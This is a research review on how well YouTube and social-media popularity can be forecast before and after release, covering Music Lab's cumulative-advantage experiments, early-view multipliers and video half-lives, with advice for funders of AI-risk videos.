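The most relevant test is *SMTPD* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which followed 282,000 YouTube videos for 30 days from release. Its models predicted views per day from each video's cover image, title, description, tags, length, language and category, along with the uploader's follower count and number of posts. Without first-day view counts, the best model was off by about 1.5 doublings on average, or a factor of 2.8. Its rank correlation was 0.86, where 1 means the predicted and actual orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. If outcomes are roughly lognormal, that means the model could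 pick the more popular of two random videos about five times out of six.

Xu and colleagues don't report an R², but their average error implies one of about 0.8 on log views if the errors follow a bell curve. That is far higher than in any of the Twitter studies, so the objection seems partly right. Much of the difference, though, comes from the mixture of videos. Views per day in this dataset have a standard deviation of 4.15 doublings (2.88 in natural log units), so much of the R² comes from separating almost unwatched videos from popular ones, which funders rarely need help with. If the same errors applied to a narrower set of videos, R² would be about 0.58 with a standard deviation of 2 natural log units and about 0.25 with 1.5. Even with an R² of 0.8, the 90% range for a single video runs from about an eighth of the forecast to more than eight times it.

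Account data still seem to matter most. *MVP* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that won a 2025 contest to predict the popularity of short videos, also on a log scale. The model combined an analysis of the video frames with captions, posting times and data about the account, including followers, total likes and the average popularity of earlier posts. Its average error was 17.5% of the score. The error rose only to 18.2% without the video analysis and 18.1% without the text analysis, but to 30.1% without the account data. For a video with a score of 10, leaving out the account data would increase the error in predicted popularity from a factor of 3.4 to a factor of 8.

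Follower count was only the fourth most important feature in that model, behind two measures of likes and the number of videos posted. The test may overstate how well account data predicts reach. If the organisers recorded an account's total likes after the video came out, the total would include likes from the video itself. The model also tended to underestimate the most popular videos, which determine a programme's total reach.

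Newer methods have improved forecasts unevenly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Further and Wider*, built a model that examines up to 100 frames of a short video and compares the video with groups of earlier ones. They tested it against 11 other methods on three datasets. If they scaled the squared error by the variance, as is usual, its R² values were 0.29, 0.42 and 0.51. Its squared error was only about 4% lower than that of a method that won a similar contest in 2020 on the largest dataset, which had 19,307 videos, but 45% lower on a set of 4,000 videos. When Xu and colleagues tested forecasts made without first-day views, the 2020 method did best, ahead of more elaborate neural networks.

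For accounts with little history, the new model's rank correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.53 on one dataset and from 0.65 to 0.28 on another. This is a problem for fellowships and small grants, which often go to creators with little history.

Many other published results look more impressive than they are. *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025) describes a study that predicted YouTube popularity with over 90% accuracy, but that study's definition of popularity included the subscriber count. Accuracy can also be high because the prediction is easy. Fewer than 3% of the cascades in Martin and colleagues' data reached ten retweets, so someone who always predicted fewer than ten would be right over 97% of the time. *To Post or Not to Post* (Abbar, Castillo and Sanfilippo, 2018) lists earlier content-based forecasts with R² values from 0.34 to 0.54, but these covered tweets of news articles, votes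 on Reddit images and comments on Facebook posts. The forecast with an R² of 0.34 also relied partly on how widely people had tweeted each news source's articles on average, which is a measure of past success. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that differences in data, targets and methods still prevent fair comparisons across the field.

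How long people watch may be easier to predict than how many of them click. *Engagement Prediction of Short Videos with Large Multimodal Models* (2025) mentions a model built on 5.3 million YouTube videos that accurately predicted engagement measures, such as the average share of a video that people watch, from content and channel data alone. That would help estimate one term in the formula for viewer-minutes, but most of the error would still come from the number of views, which varies far more.

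### A forecast range for one video

A funder can turn an R² on log views into a range. Suppose that log views have a standard deviation of 2 across the videos under consideration, and that a predictor explains half of the variance. The steps are:

1. The total variance is 2² = 4, and half of it, 2, remains unexplained.
2. The standard deviation of the forecast error is √2, or about 1.41.
3. On a bell curve, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, which here is 2.33.
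4. Undoing the logarithm gives e^2.33, or about 10.

The 90% range therefore runs from a tenth of the central forecast to ten times it. For a forecast of 100,000 views, the range is 10,000 to a million, and about one video in twenty would exceed a million. If large errors are more common than a bell curve implies, the top of the range would be too low.

| R² on log views | 90% range: divide and multiply the forecast by |
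|---|---|
| 0 | 27 |
| 0.2 | 19 |
| 0.34 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 |

Even an R² of 0.9, which would be extraordinary, leaves a nearly threefold error in either direction. The R² values from Martin and colleagues don't belong in this table because they appear to be for raw counts.

The central forecast is a median, and with an unexplained variance of 2, the mean is 2.7 times as high. A funder who adds up fifty central forecasts will therefore badly underestimate the expected total. The predictor still makes that total much easier to predict. For fifty videos with the same forecast, the standard error of the average is about 36% of the mean, compared with roughly 100% when σ is 2 and the funder knows nothing about the channels.

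For a creator with a track record, measuring how much views vary across their own videos is simpler than using R². Suppose the natural logs of one channel's views have a standard deviation of 1. With fifty earlier videos, the 90% range for the next one is a factor of 5.3 either way. With five it is about 6, and with one it is 10. The first few videos therefore remove most of the uncertainty about a channel's typical views, and more history helps very little because views still vary from one video to the next. This method only works if the new video resembles the earlier ones, and a channel's first video about AI risk may not.

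## Why the same work can succeed or fail

One creator's videos get different numbers of views partly because the videos differ and partly by chance. View counts alone can't separate the two, because a creator releases each video once, and nobody sees how it would have done if other people had found it first. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by giving the same songs to several separate audiences. When people could see what others had chosen, popularity became more unequal, and it became harder to predict which songs would do well.

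### The Music Lab experiment

The experiment, known as Music Lab, needed music that nobody knew. Salganik and colleagues drew about 200 bands at random from the paying members of a music website, dropped the better-known ones and wrote to the others. Fifty-one bands agreed to take part, and the researchers used one song from each of 48, the most that would fit legibly on a screen. A student radio DJ and the music editor of a youth website recognised none of the bands.

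Most of the 14,341 participants came from that youth website, and most were teenagers or young adults in the United States. Each participant saw a menu of the 48 songs, clicked on one to hear it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it. People could repeat this as often as they liked, but the typical participant listened to one song and downloaded nothing.

The website randomly assigned a fifth of participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned the rest to one of eight "influence worlds", where they also saw how many earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero and nobody saw the counts from another world, so the experiment ran eight separate times with the same songs and similar people.

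Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with different displays. From October to December 2004, 7,149 people saw the songs in a grid, in a random order that differed from person to person. From December to March 2005, another 7,192 people saw the songs in a single column. People in the influence worlds saw the most downloaded song at the top, while the independent group still saw the songs in random order. Each influence world had about 700 people, and each independent group about 1,400.

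The ranked list had a much stronger effect on which songs people tried. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that people in the grid worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song at the time, and about a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. With the ranked list, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

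### Inequality and unpredictability

The measure of a song's success was its market share, m, which is its downloads divided by all the downloads in its world. For inequality, Salganik and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share and close to 1 when one song has nearly everything. Because the shares add up to 1, the formula is

G = Σ_i Σ_j |m_i − m_j| / (2S)

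where S is the number of songs and the sums run over all of them. A song's unpredictability is the average difference between its market shares in two worlds:

u_i = Σ |m_ij − m_ik| / (number of pairs of worlds)

Here m_ij is song i's share of downloads in world j, and the sum runs over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds. A song with 2% of downloads in four worlds and 6% in the other four has a u of about 2.3 percentage points. The unpredictability of the whole market, U, is the average of u over all 48 songs.

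Shares would differ a little between groups even without any influence, because the groups contain different people. To measure this, the researchers randomly split the independent group into two halves of about 700 people, compared them, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

| | Grid in random order | List ranked by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
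| Gini coefficient, eight influence worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Every influence world was more unequal than the independent group, and every world with a ranked list was more unequal than any world with a grid. Unpredictability was also higher in the influence worlds than between halves of the independent group, and chance would not easily explain the difference (p < 0.01 for the grid and p < 0.001 for the list). Salganik and Watts estimate that unpredictability was about 50% higher with the ranked list than with the grid, but that difference is less certain (p ≈ 0.06).

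Quality still mattered, if quality means a song's market share in the independent group. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly, the worst rarely did well, and almost any other result was possible. The same song finished first in seven of the eight ranked worlds, but in the eighth it lost to a song that was not especially popular elsewhere. The best songs had the least predictable market shares, while songs of middling quality had the least predictable ranks.

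A forecaster who knew exactly how much people liked each song would still make large errors. Salganik and Watts tested this by using the shares from the independent group to predict the shares in the ranked worlds. These forecasts had only 16% less total error than assuming that all 48 songs would do equally well, and on average they were wrong by about 65% of a typical song's share. Some of that error was not luck, because influence predictably widens the gap between good and bad songs. A forecaster who allowed for this would do better than one who used the independent shares unchanged.

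Quality also depends on the audience. Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked version with 2,930 people who were older, more often male and more international. The songs' average ranks correlated at only 0.52 with those from the younger audience. A slow acoustic song called "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight younger worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two older ones. Compared with assuming equal shares, using the shares from an older influence world to predict those in a younger one reduced the error by 2%, while predicting in the other direction increased it by 3%. Salganik and Watts call these comparisons suggestive, but the results are a reason to doubt that a video's success with one audience will carry over to another.

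For the older group, songs' shares among independent listeners reduced the error in predicting their success in the influence worlds by 38%, more than twice the reduction for the younger group. Older participants also listened to about twice as many songs each, and Salganik and Watts suspect that this kept good songs from going unnoticed.

### How an early lead grows

Because the website assigned people to groups at random, the differences between the groups show that seeing other people's choices caused the extra inequality and unpredictability. This process is called cumulative advantage. A few early downloads lead more people to try a song, some of them download it, and the higher count attracts still more people.

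Early choices had the most influence when they also determined a song's place on the page. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the Music Lab data and compared how well a song's popularity was predicted by its market share among the first 30 people and by its share in the independent condition. In the ranked worlds, early shares had a correlation of 0.72 with shares among everyone who came later, while independent shares had a correlation of 0.56 with shares in those worlds. In the grid worlds, the correlations were 0.32 for early shares and 0.74 for independent shares. Thirty people in a ranked world made only about 40 downloads between them, fewer than one per song.

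Part of the early songs' advantage in the ranked worlds came from their position rather than from copying. Hashemi and colleagues found that people in the independent group strongly favoured songs near the top of the list, even though the order was random. A song that rose to the top would have gained listeners even if the page had hidden the counts.

False popularity can also make a song popular. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran another version of the experiment with 12,207 participants. After a start-up period, they reversed the ranking in two worlds. The most popular song swapped places and download counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. The false counts also weakened the link between appeal and popularity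 and reduced total downloads, perhaps because they directed listeners to less appealing songs.

In a 2014 field experiment, Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues chose campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that had no donations yet, and randomly gave each one zero, one or four donations. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reports that campaigns given four donations went on to collect 8.16 times as many as those given none and 1.91 times as many as those given one, though the second difference could be chance. The number of campaigns that reached their funding goal did not differ detectably between the groups. Receiving any initial donations seems to have helped much more than receiving extra ones, but even that help may not have decided whether a campaign succeeded.

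The team did the same with unrated product reviews on the website Epinions, choosing good reviews and giving them zero, one or four positive ratings. Reviews given four received 1.19 times as many further positive ratings as those given none, but only 0.91 times as many as those given one. The effect was far smaller than on Kickstarter. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2013 test of false ratings by Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor, which found that one arbitrary positive rating led to herding, in which people follow earlier choices.

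Popularity counts can also affect what people make. Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, asked 1,008 people to pick a small black-and-white image, alter it and add the result to a collection for the next person. Showing how often earlier participants had picked each image raised the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from 0.61 to 0.69. It also made the collections less varied, and people made smaller changes to the images they chose. Video creators can see one another's view counts and may respond in the same way. If many copy a recent hit, competing videos become more alike, which probably makes it harder to predict which will do well.

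### When popularity corrects itself

Van de Rijt argues that people usually copy others too weakly for cumulative advantage to keep a less-liked song on top forever. Suppose that 15% of people would independently choose option A over option B, but that A happens to get 95% of the early choices. For A to keep that share, at least 95% of the next people would have to choose it. If people instead give equal weight to their own taste and to A's popularity, only 55% will. A's share falls, the next people see a weaker signal, and its share falls further.

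How quickly this happens depends on how strongly people copy. Let w be the weight they give to popularity and 1 − w the weight they give to their own taste. The gap between A's share and its natural 15% shrinks roughly as n^−(1 − w), where n is the number of choices so far. If A has 95 of the first 100 choices and w is 0.5, its share falls to about 18% after 100,000 choices. If w is 0.9, its share is still about 55%, and if w is 1, the early lead never shrinks.

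To test whether Music Lab's song rankings corrected themselves over time, van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the rankings in each half with the independent group's. The later half matched better in 15 of the 16 worlds. In a recalculation by Hashemi and colleagues, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the grid worlds and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the ranked worlds.

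These correlations could not have reached 1, because a few hundred downloads give only a rough ranking. Van de Rijt estimated that independent choices would have produced correlations of about 0.79 in the later half of the grid version and 0.75 in the ranked version. The grid worlds had almost reached their estimate, but the ranked worlds were still some way below theirs. The inverted worlds were moving in the same direction. In all 20 pairs of swapped songs where the false counts favoured the worse song, the better song gained on the worse one.

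Van de Rijt does not dispute that influence made market shares more unequal and harder to predict. The reanalysis concerns the order of the songs, which can be identical in two worlds even if the best song gets 10% of downloads in one and 20% in the other. A funder usually wants to know how many people a video will reach, so predicting the correct ranking would solve only part of the problem.

Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment that lasted long enough for the correction to finish. Its 5,068 participants answered seven questions, such as which of two wallpapers or pieces of music they preferred. In a control group, between 31% and 41% of people chose the less popular option. The main group saw false counts in which this option had about 93% of earlier choices. Roughly half of the first 100 people in that group chose it, which implies a w of only about 0.3. The option the control group preferred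 eventually took the lead on all seven questions.

The result changed when an option's popularity also affected whether people could see it. In another group, each person saw only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen A, the computer recorded A as the person's choice without asking. In this group, the option that fewer people naturally preferred kept its lead on two of the seven questions.

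A short calculation shows why. Let p be A's share of past choices and a the chance that someone who sees both options picks A. The share of new choices that go to A is

p² + 2p(1 − p)a

This is larger than p whenever a is above one half, so A keeps growing if the people who see both options are even slightly inclined to follow the crowd. When a is below one half, correction is slow because most people never see the alternative. With p at 93%, only about 13% of people see both options, so if 40% of them pick A, A still gets about 92% of new choices.

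Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with language models instead of people, using 168,480 simulated participants built from 13 models. Every model's results became less predictable when the participants could see earlier recommendations, and later choices did not reliably correct early mistakes. This shows that feedback can produce very different outcomes from the same starting point without any human psychology. But the experiment is poor evidence about human viewers, because the models read the lyrics of computer-generated songs instead of listening to music, each population was copies of one model with different invented profiles, and most of the models followed the crowd much more closely than the people in Music Lab did.

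### What a large view count says about a video

If self-correction worked on YouTube as it did in van de Rijt's main experiment, the reach of a video with millions of viewers would mostly reflect how much people liked it. Early luck might decide its first thousand views but would have little effect on the next million. A video that people disliked would lose its lead, and a better one that had started badly would catch up.

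That works only if people keep coming across both videos. In Music Lab, every song stayed on the page. With the ranked list, each visitor still had about a 5% chance of choosing a song in the middle, which would give it roughly 35 listeners in a world of 700. A YouTube video that starts badly may not get a second chance, because people can't choose a video that neither YouTube nor a friend shows them. Overrated videos are therefore probably corrected more often on YouTube than underrated ones, because many people see an overrated video and can turn away from it, while few ever come across an underrated one.

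Videos also have little time to find an audience. In Rossetto and Schuldt's data, videos appeared to collect most of their views within a few days, while new videos keep arriving to compete with them. The songs in Music Lab, by contrast, all started together and had no new competition for two months or more.

A funder can reasonably conclude that a video with five million views appeals to a wide audience, since the worst songs rarely did well even with luck. But the video isn't necessarily five times as appealing as a similar one with a million views, because influence turns small differences in quality into large differences in views and adds differences unrelated to quality. A video can also have wide appeal without being accurate or teaching viewers anything useful about AI risk.

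### From songs to videos

YouTube shares the conditions that produced cumulative advantage in Music Lab. People have more choices than they can try, can't be sure they will like something before trying it, and can see how popular it already is. Popular items also tend to appear more prominently.

But inequality was much milder in Music Lab than on YouTube. For a lognormal distribution, the Gini coefficient is 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1, where σ is the spread in log popularity and Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. In the ranked version, the independent group's Gini of 0.19 corresponds to a σ of about 0.34, and the influence worlds' average of about 0.50 corresponds to a σ of about 0.95. Influence nearly tripled σ, but even the higher value is less than half of the 2.2 to 2.4 found in the YouTube genres closest to AI risk. Music Lab shows that luck can matter a great deal,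 but it doesn't measure how much of YouTube's inequality comes from luck.

Several differences between the experiment and YouTube affect how well anyone could predict a video's reach:

| Difference on YouTube | Likely effect on predictability |
|---|---|
| Far more than 48 items compete for attention | Lower, because people try a smaller share of them |
| Viewers can share and discuss what they watch | Lower, because one early fan can bring in many people |
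| Many people see only what YouTube recommends | Lower, if recommendations favour what is already popular |
| The public count includes people who left at once, while a download came after listening | Lower, because the count is a worse guide to quality |
| Different viewers get different recommendations | Unclear: a video can find its own audience, but each audience may start its own feedback |
| Many more people can choose | Higher, if they still come across less popular videos |
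| Creators already have audiences | Higher, because a video doesn't start from zero |

Salganik and colleagues expected influence to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing, reviews and news coverage play a part. They also thought a longer list of songs would have increased both inequality and unpredictability. They expected songs of more similar quality to produce less inequality but more unpredictability. This last case could apply to a funder choosing between several competent scripts for the same channel, since their differences in appeal may be small compared with the effect of luck.

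The creator's existing audience is the most important difference in the other direction. Salganik and colleagues chose unknown bands, so a few strangers could decide which song took an early lead. On an established channel, subscribers provide many of the early views, and the creator knows roughly how large that first group is before release. Chance then has more influence on how far the video spreads beyond subscribers than on its early views.

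An audience can be the result of earlier luck. A creator whose third video became popular by chance may gain subscribers who watch the next twenty, while an equally good creator stays small. The first creator's later videos are easier to forecast, but the difference between the two channels doesn't prove that one creator is more skilled. So Music Lab is a better model for a fellow with 6,000 followers than for a sponsored episode of SciShow.

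## What early views and shares reveal

Forecasts based on a video's early views and shares are much more accurate than forecasts made before release, because some of the luck that made Music Lab's songs so unpredictable has already had its effect. The forecaster can see how well the video started and only has to predict how far it will go from there. But these forecasts come too late to help a funder choose which video to pay for, since most of the production money is spent before the first views arrive.

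### From day seven to day thirty

The standard method comes from Szabo and Huberman's *Predicting the popularity of online content* (2008). They followed 7,146 YouTube videos from April 2008, taking them from the site's list of recent uploads so that the sample wouldn't favour popular ones. They also collected about 60 million votes cast on Digg, where users voted for links to news stories, in the second half of 2007, but studied only stories that had reached the front page, about 7% of submissions.

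On both sites, the logarithm of an item's early popularity predicted the logarithm of its later popularity:

ln N(t₂) = ln N(t₁) + ln r(t₁, t₂) + ξ

Here N(t) is the number of views or votes by time t, r is a multiplier that is the same for every item, and ξ is a random error that averages zero. Without the logarithms, the formula is N(t₂) = r × N(t₁) × e^ξ. This error multiplies the forecast, so forecasts for popular and unpopular videos are off by similar percentages.

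For YouTube, the multiplier from day seven to day thirty was 2.13. Take a video with 40,000 views after a week, and suppose that ξ has a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure):

1. The central forecast for day thirty is 40,000 × 2.13, or about 85,000 views.
2. The 90% range is a factor of e^(1.645 × 0.5), or 2.3, either way. That gives 37,000 to 194,000, although the video already has 40,000 and can't lose them.
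3. The mean is e^(0.5²/2), or 1.13, times the central forecast, which is about 97,000.

Szabo and Huberman also tried a multiplier that minimises the squared percentage error. With the same invented spread, it would forecast only about 59,000 views. The forecast is this low because an overestimate can be wrong by several hundred percent, while an underestimate can't be wrong by more than 100%. A producer who used this multiplier to add up expected views across many videos would badly underestimate the total.

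Szabo and Huberman report that forecasts reached "10% accuracy" after about two hours on Digg and ten days on YouTube. Their error measure squares the percentage error, so if the 10% refers to that measure, the typical miss was closer to 32%. For YouTube, the correlation between views on day five and day thirty was 0.92 for log views and 0.7 for raw views. They report a lower correlation of 0.77 for the line fitted from day seven.

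The Digg results look better partly because the calculations left out the 11% of stories that stopped gaining votes unusually early. But most of the difference comes from how people use the two sites. Digg stories stopped attracting attention after about a day, while people kept finding YouTube videos through search, and the longer a video stays useful, the harder it is to forecast its total views.

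The hour of release can also distort early figures. A Digg story that reached the front page at noon got about 400 votes in two hours, compared with about 200 for one that reached it at midnight. Szabo and Huberman corrected for this by measuring time in votes cast across the whole site. A producer can make a similar correction by comparing a new video with earlier ones released at the same time of day.

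The 2.13 multiplier is unsuitable for videos today. It comes from 2008, and most of the sample had between 10 and 10,000 views after a week. A channel can easily calculate its own multiplier by averaging ln(day-thirty views / day-seven views) over its past videos and taking the exponential of the result.

### Predicting whether a cascade will double

Some of this accuracy is automatic because early views count toward the total being predicted. With a multiplier of 2.13, a typical video has 47% of its first month's views by day seven. Cheng and colleagues removed this advantage in their Facebook study by raising the target as reshares accumulated. Their model used a photo's first k reshares to predict whether the photo would reach the median final size of all photos with at least k reshares.

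About half of the cascades that reach a given size k go on to double it, so their median final size is about 2k. The task is therefore to predict whether a cascade will double, and guessing is right 50% of the time.

The test used 150,572 photos with a total of 9.2 million reshares. After five reshares, the model predicted with 79.5% accuracy whether a photo would reach ten. Accuracy was 92.6% when the task was only to separate the top quarter of photos from the bottom quarter.

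| Information the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% |
| Timing of early views and reshares | 78.0% |
| The people who reshared | 73.0% |
| Everything except timing | 72.2% |
| Shape of the cascade and links between sharers | 67.1% |
| The original poster | 63.7% |
| The photo and its caption | 55.8% |

The speed of early resharing was almost enough by itself to predict which cascades would grow. The best single predictor was how quickly the later reshares among the first five arrived, which gave 73% accuracy. The pattern of sharing also helped, since photos that several people reshared directly from the original post grew more often than photos that passed down a chain from one person to the next. Cascades started by pages were easier to predict (over 80%) than those started by individual users (just under 70%).

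Predictions became more accurate as k, the number of reshares already observed, grew. It was easier to predict whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten, even though a larger k also means predicting further ahead. One likely reason is that 25 reshares give a more reliable picture of who is sharing than five do, and averages over the sharers did become more informative as k grew. Timing stayed about as useful, while the original poster and the content of the photo mattered less.

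Cheng and colleagues also kept the prediction target fixed and varied how much of each cascade the model could use. Accuracy rose steadily with every extra reshare and did not level off early. The first reshares were less useful for distinguishing among cascades that all passed 1,000 reshares than among those that all passed 100. Early signals are better for identifying likely successes than for predicting which of them will become enormous.

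Predicting whether a photo's reshares will double is much easier than predicting their final number, because a photo that goes from five reshares to eleven counts the same as one that goes from five to 50,000. A forecaster who always predicted a small cascade would be right most of the time about whether a photo will reach 10,000 reshares, but that strategy doesn't work for predicting doubling.

For the same reason, a forecast of doubling tells a funder little about the chance of very large growth. Under a power law with an exponent of 2, close to the one in their data, one cascade in 32 (about 3%) grows at least 32-fold. Suppose the model predicts doubling for half of all cascades. Even if that half includes every cascade that grows at least 32-fold, a forecast of doubling raises the chance of such growth only to one in 16 (about 6%).

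### The same photo, shared many times

Facebook users often upload copies of the same picture, which gave Cheng and colleagues a natural version of Music Lab. They found 983 groups of identical photos, with 38,073 separate cascades. Within a group, one or a few copies usually got most of the reshares. The average Gini coefficient was 0.79, higher than in any of Music Lab's worlds.

The researchers then took ten random copies from each group and used the early reshares to predict which copy would do best. The model picked the right one 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They write that the winner was almost always among the model's top two choices, but their own figures contradict this. The average of 1 divided by the winner's predicted rank was 0.66, and it would have been about 0.75 if the winner had always ranked first or second.

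Timing was again the best clue. Copies of the same content can have very different results, but early activity can still show which one is ahead. Luck alone doesn't explain the differences, because the people and pages who posted the copies had different audiences. Earlier uploads also had an advantage. In groups with at least ten copies, the largest cascade was twice as likely to come from the first fifth of uploads as from the last fifth.

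### Why speed predicts without explaining

Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Predictability of Popularity*, tested whether early sharing predicts popularity outside Facebook. They studied songs on Last.fm, photos on Flickr, books on Goodreads and links on Twitter. They predicted whether an item's popularity would end up above the median, using data on the first five people to like or share it. Accuracy ranged from 73% for Goodreads to 83% for Twitter. The time an item took to reach its fifth person was enough on its own to give over 70% accuracy on every site.

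Models based on speed also worked on sites they had not been trained on, losing no more than about five percentage points. Other clues transferred badly. Of 25 features of the early adopters and their networks, 12 predicted higher popularity on one site but lower popularity on another.

Shulman and colleagues then compared only items that had reached five people in about the same time. Accuracy fell below 65% on all three sites where they could run the test. Most of the forecasting power had come from observing that fast starters tend to stay ahead. They may stay ahead because they are better or because an early lead brings more exposure, and the forecast works equally well either way. Funders can't specify a fast start when they commission a script, and the researchers conclude that such models are useful for promoting content but much less so for deciding what to create.

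The speed of early sharing can also mislead. *Feature Driven and Point Process Approaches for Popularity Prediction* (Mishra, Rizoiu and Xie, 2016) describes two tweets about the death of the actor who played Mr Spock. One got 219 retweets in 12 minutes and then stopped, while the other took two and a half hours to get 224. In the paper's model, each retweet can trigger more, depending on the sharer's following, the appeal of the content and how quickly people forget it. A post with a reproduction number of 0.9, meaning that each share directly triggers 0.9 more on average, gets an average of 9 reshares in total, and one with 0.95 gets 19. A small error in estimating that number from the first few minutes can therefore double the forecast for a very shareable post.

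### How quickly views arrive

The faster views come in, the less time a producer has to watch them before acting. The usual measure of this speed is the half-life, the time an item takes to collect half of its views. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) reports a median of about 80 minutes for tweets, and about 95% of tweets get practically no further views after a day.

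*Half-life of Youtube News Videos* covers 48,406 videos from 624 news channels in 75 countries. It measures how long each video took to get half of its first-day views, so it doesn't show how long interest lasts beyond the first day. The average was 7.3 hours and the median was 6, compared with 12 if views had arrived evenly. The fastest tenth of videos took 3 hours or less, and the slowest tenth took 10 or more. Country averages ranged from 4 hours in Malta and Taiwan to 15 in Saudi Arabia.

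The researchers grouped the growth curves of videos from American and German channels into four shapes. Some videos rose quickly and then levelled off, some slowed gradually from the start, some grew at a steady rate, and some rose in steps with flat stretches between them. A forecast that applies one multiplier to every video's early views will be too high for the first shape and can be far too low for the last.

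The researchers also predicted which videos would have short or long half-lives, mostly from facts available at upload, such as the topic, posting time and length. The best model was right 82.5% of the time, but only after they removed the middle 40% of videos. Predictions based on each channel's usual half-life were right 71% of the time. These forecasts cover how quickly a video gets its views, not how many it gets, and a short half-life can simply mean that a video stopped getting views.

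Advocacy videos keep gaining views after the first day. *Whose Advantage?* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tracked YouTube videos on abortion, gun control and Black Lives Matter for 120 days. It took 3 days for three quarters of the left-leaning abortion videos to reach half of their 120-day views, and 9 days for three quarters of the right-leaning ones. After one day, 57% of the left-leaning videos and 26% of the right-leaning ones were halfway. The same first-day count would therefore imply quite different totals for the two groups, even though they cover the same subject on the same platform. All of these videos had at least 100 tweets linking to them, so they were more widely discussed than most.

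Figueiredo, Almeida and colleagues (2014), in *On the Dynamics of Social Media Popularity*, found that news videos on YouTube tended to hold attention only briefly, while music videos stayed popular and people usually found them through search. An AI risk video about last week's model release probably behaves like news. An explanation of why advanced AI might be hard to control is more likely to collect views for years, so its final total is harder to forecast from the first week.

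### Late revivals

Some videos become popular again after people have stopped tracking their views. Yu, Xie and Sanner (2015), in *The Lifecyle of a Youtube Video*, examined two years of daily views for 172,841 videos tweeted in 2009. They divided each video's history into rising and falling phases and found an average of 3.3 per video. Nearly three quarters of the most popular 5% had at least three phases. One video about venting a portable air conditioner peaked every summer.

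Over 60% of news videos spent at least nine tenths of the two years in a single long decline, compared with only about 20% of music videos. Videos in the nonprofit category ranked just behind news, while educational videos were closer to music. Yu and colleagues also found that videos at almost any level of popularity after 18 months could be in the top 5% by 24 months. Such jumps were rare, but a forecast from the first month would have missed them.

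Content that had already been popular on Facebook often became popular again. *Do Cascades Recur?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2016) followed widely shared images and videos through 2014 and found more than one burst of sharing for 59% of the image memes and 33% of the videos. The first two bursts were typically a month or more apart. Content was most likely to return if its first burst was moderately large, at around 100,000 reshares. Bigger bursts seem to have already reached much of the interested audience, leaving fewer people to share the content later.

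The researchers were much better at predicting whether an image would return than when it would. Given one image that returned and one that didn't, their model ranked them correctly 89% of the time. For timing, the equivalent figure was 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. New copies often accompanied a revival, and images that returned averaged 2,277 copies, compared with 93 for the others. But a revival didn't require copies, since 30% of the most shared individual video uploads also had a second burst.

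### Acting on a rising video

The first step is to compare a new video with the same channel's earlier videos at the same age, because 100,000 views on the first day may be poor for a channel with 20 million subscribers and extraordinary for a creator with 6,000 followers.

If a video is well ahead of its channel's usual pace, the producer can pay to promote it, translate it, cut it into short clips or start work on a follow-up. Promotion is the fastest option, but early signals identify videos that are likely to do well anyway, which may not be the ones where extra money adds the most views. In van de Rijt's account of the Kickstarter experiment, giving a campaign any donations at all helped far more than giving it extra ones. Paid views also make later forecasts less reliable, because the channel's usual multiplier comes from videos that spread without paid promotion.

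Translation reaches people who could not have watched the original, so it is less likely to pay for views that would have come anyway. Suppose a producer can afford to translate one of ten videos and expects a translation's reach to be proportional to the original's. The videos' log views have a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast error after a week is 0.5, as in the earlier example. On average, translating the video with the most views after a week then achieves about three times the reach of translating one chosen at random before release. Waiting a week is worthwhile unless the delay shrinks the translation's audience by more than two thirds.

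That calculation probably overstates how well appeal carries over to a new audience. Music Lab's songs ranked quite differently with an older and more international audience, and a video's popularity may depend on its host or on jokes that don't translate. But for 13% of the Facebook images that returned, the first two bursts of sharing came mostly from different countries, so a second audience abroad is at least possible.

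A follow-up takes longest. If a documentary needs three months of work, the original will probably be past its peak by the time the new one appears, though the subscribers it brought in will still be there. A producer can therefore wait a few weeks for better data before deciding whether to make a second video, but often has to decide about promotion sooner. Based on the 2008 multiplier, a producer who waits a week has already missed almost half of the first month's views, and for a news video even the next morning may be late.

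Funders who support a whole channel have less reason to react to one good week. *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks* (2026) uses data on 316,908 YouTube videos and finds that channels' weekly views, adjusted for scale, fluctuate irregularly, but that most channels' running averages stabilize. The clearest examples are large French media outlets that publish constantly, such as France Inter and BFMTV. A studio that releases four long videos a year would need many years to build a comparable record, so its funders will usually have to decide on the next grant before its average stabilizes.

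## The record of AI risk videos against audience size

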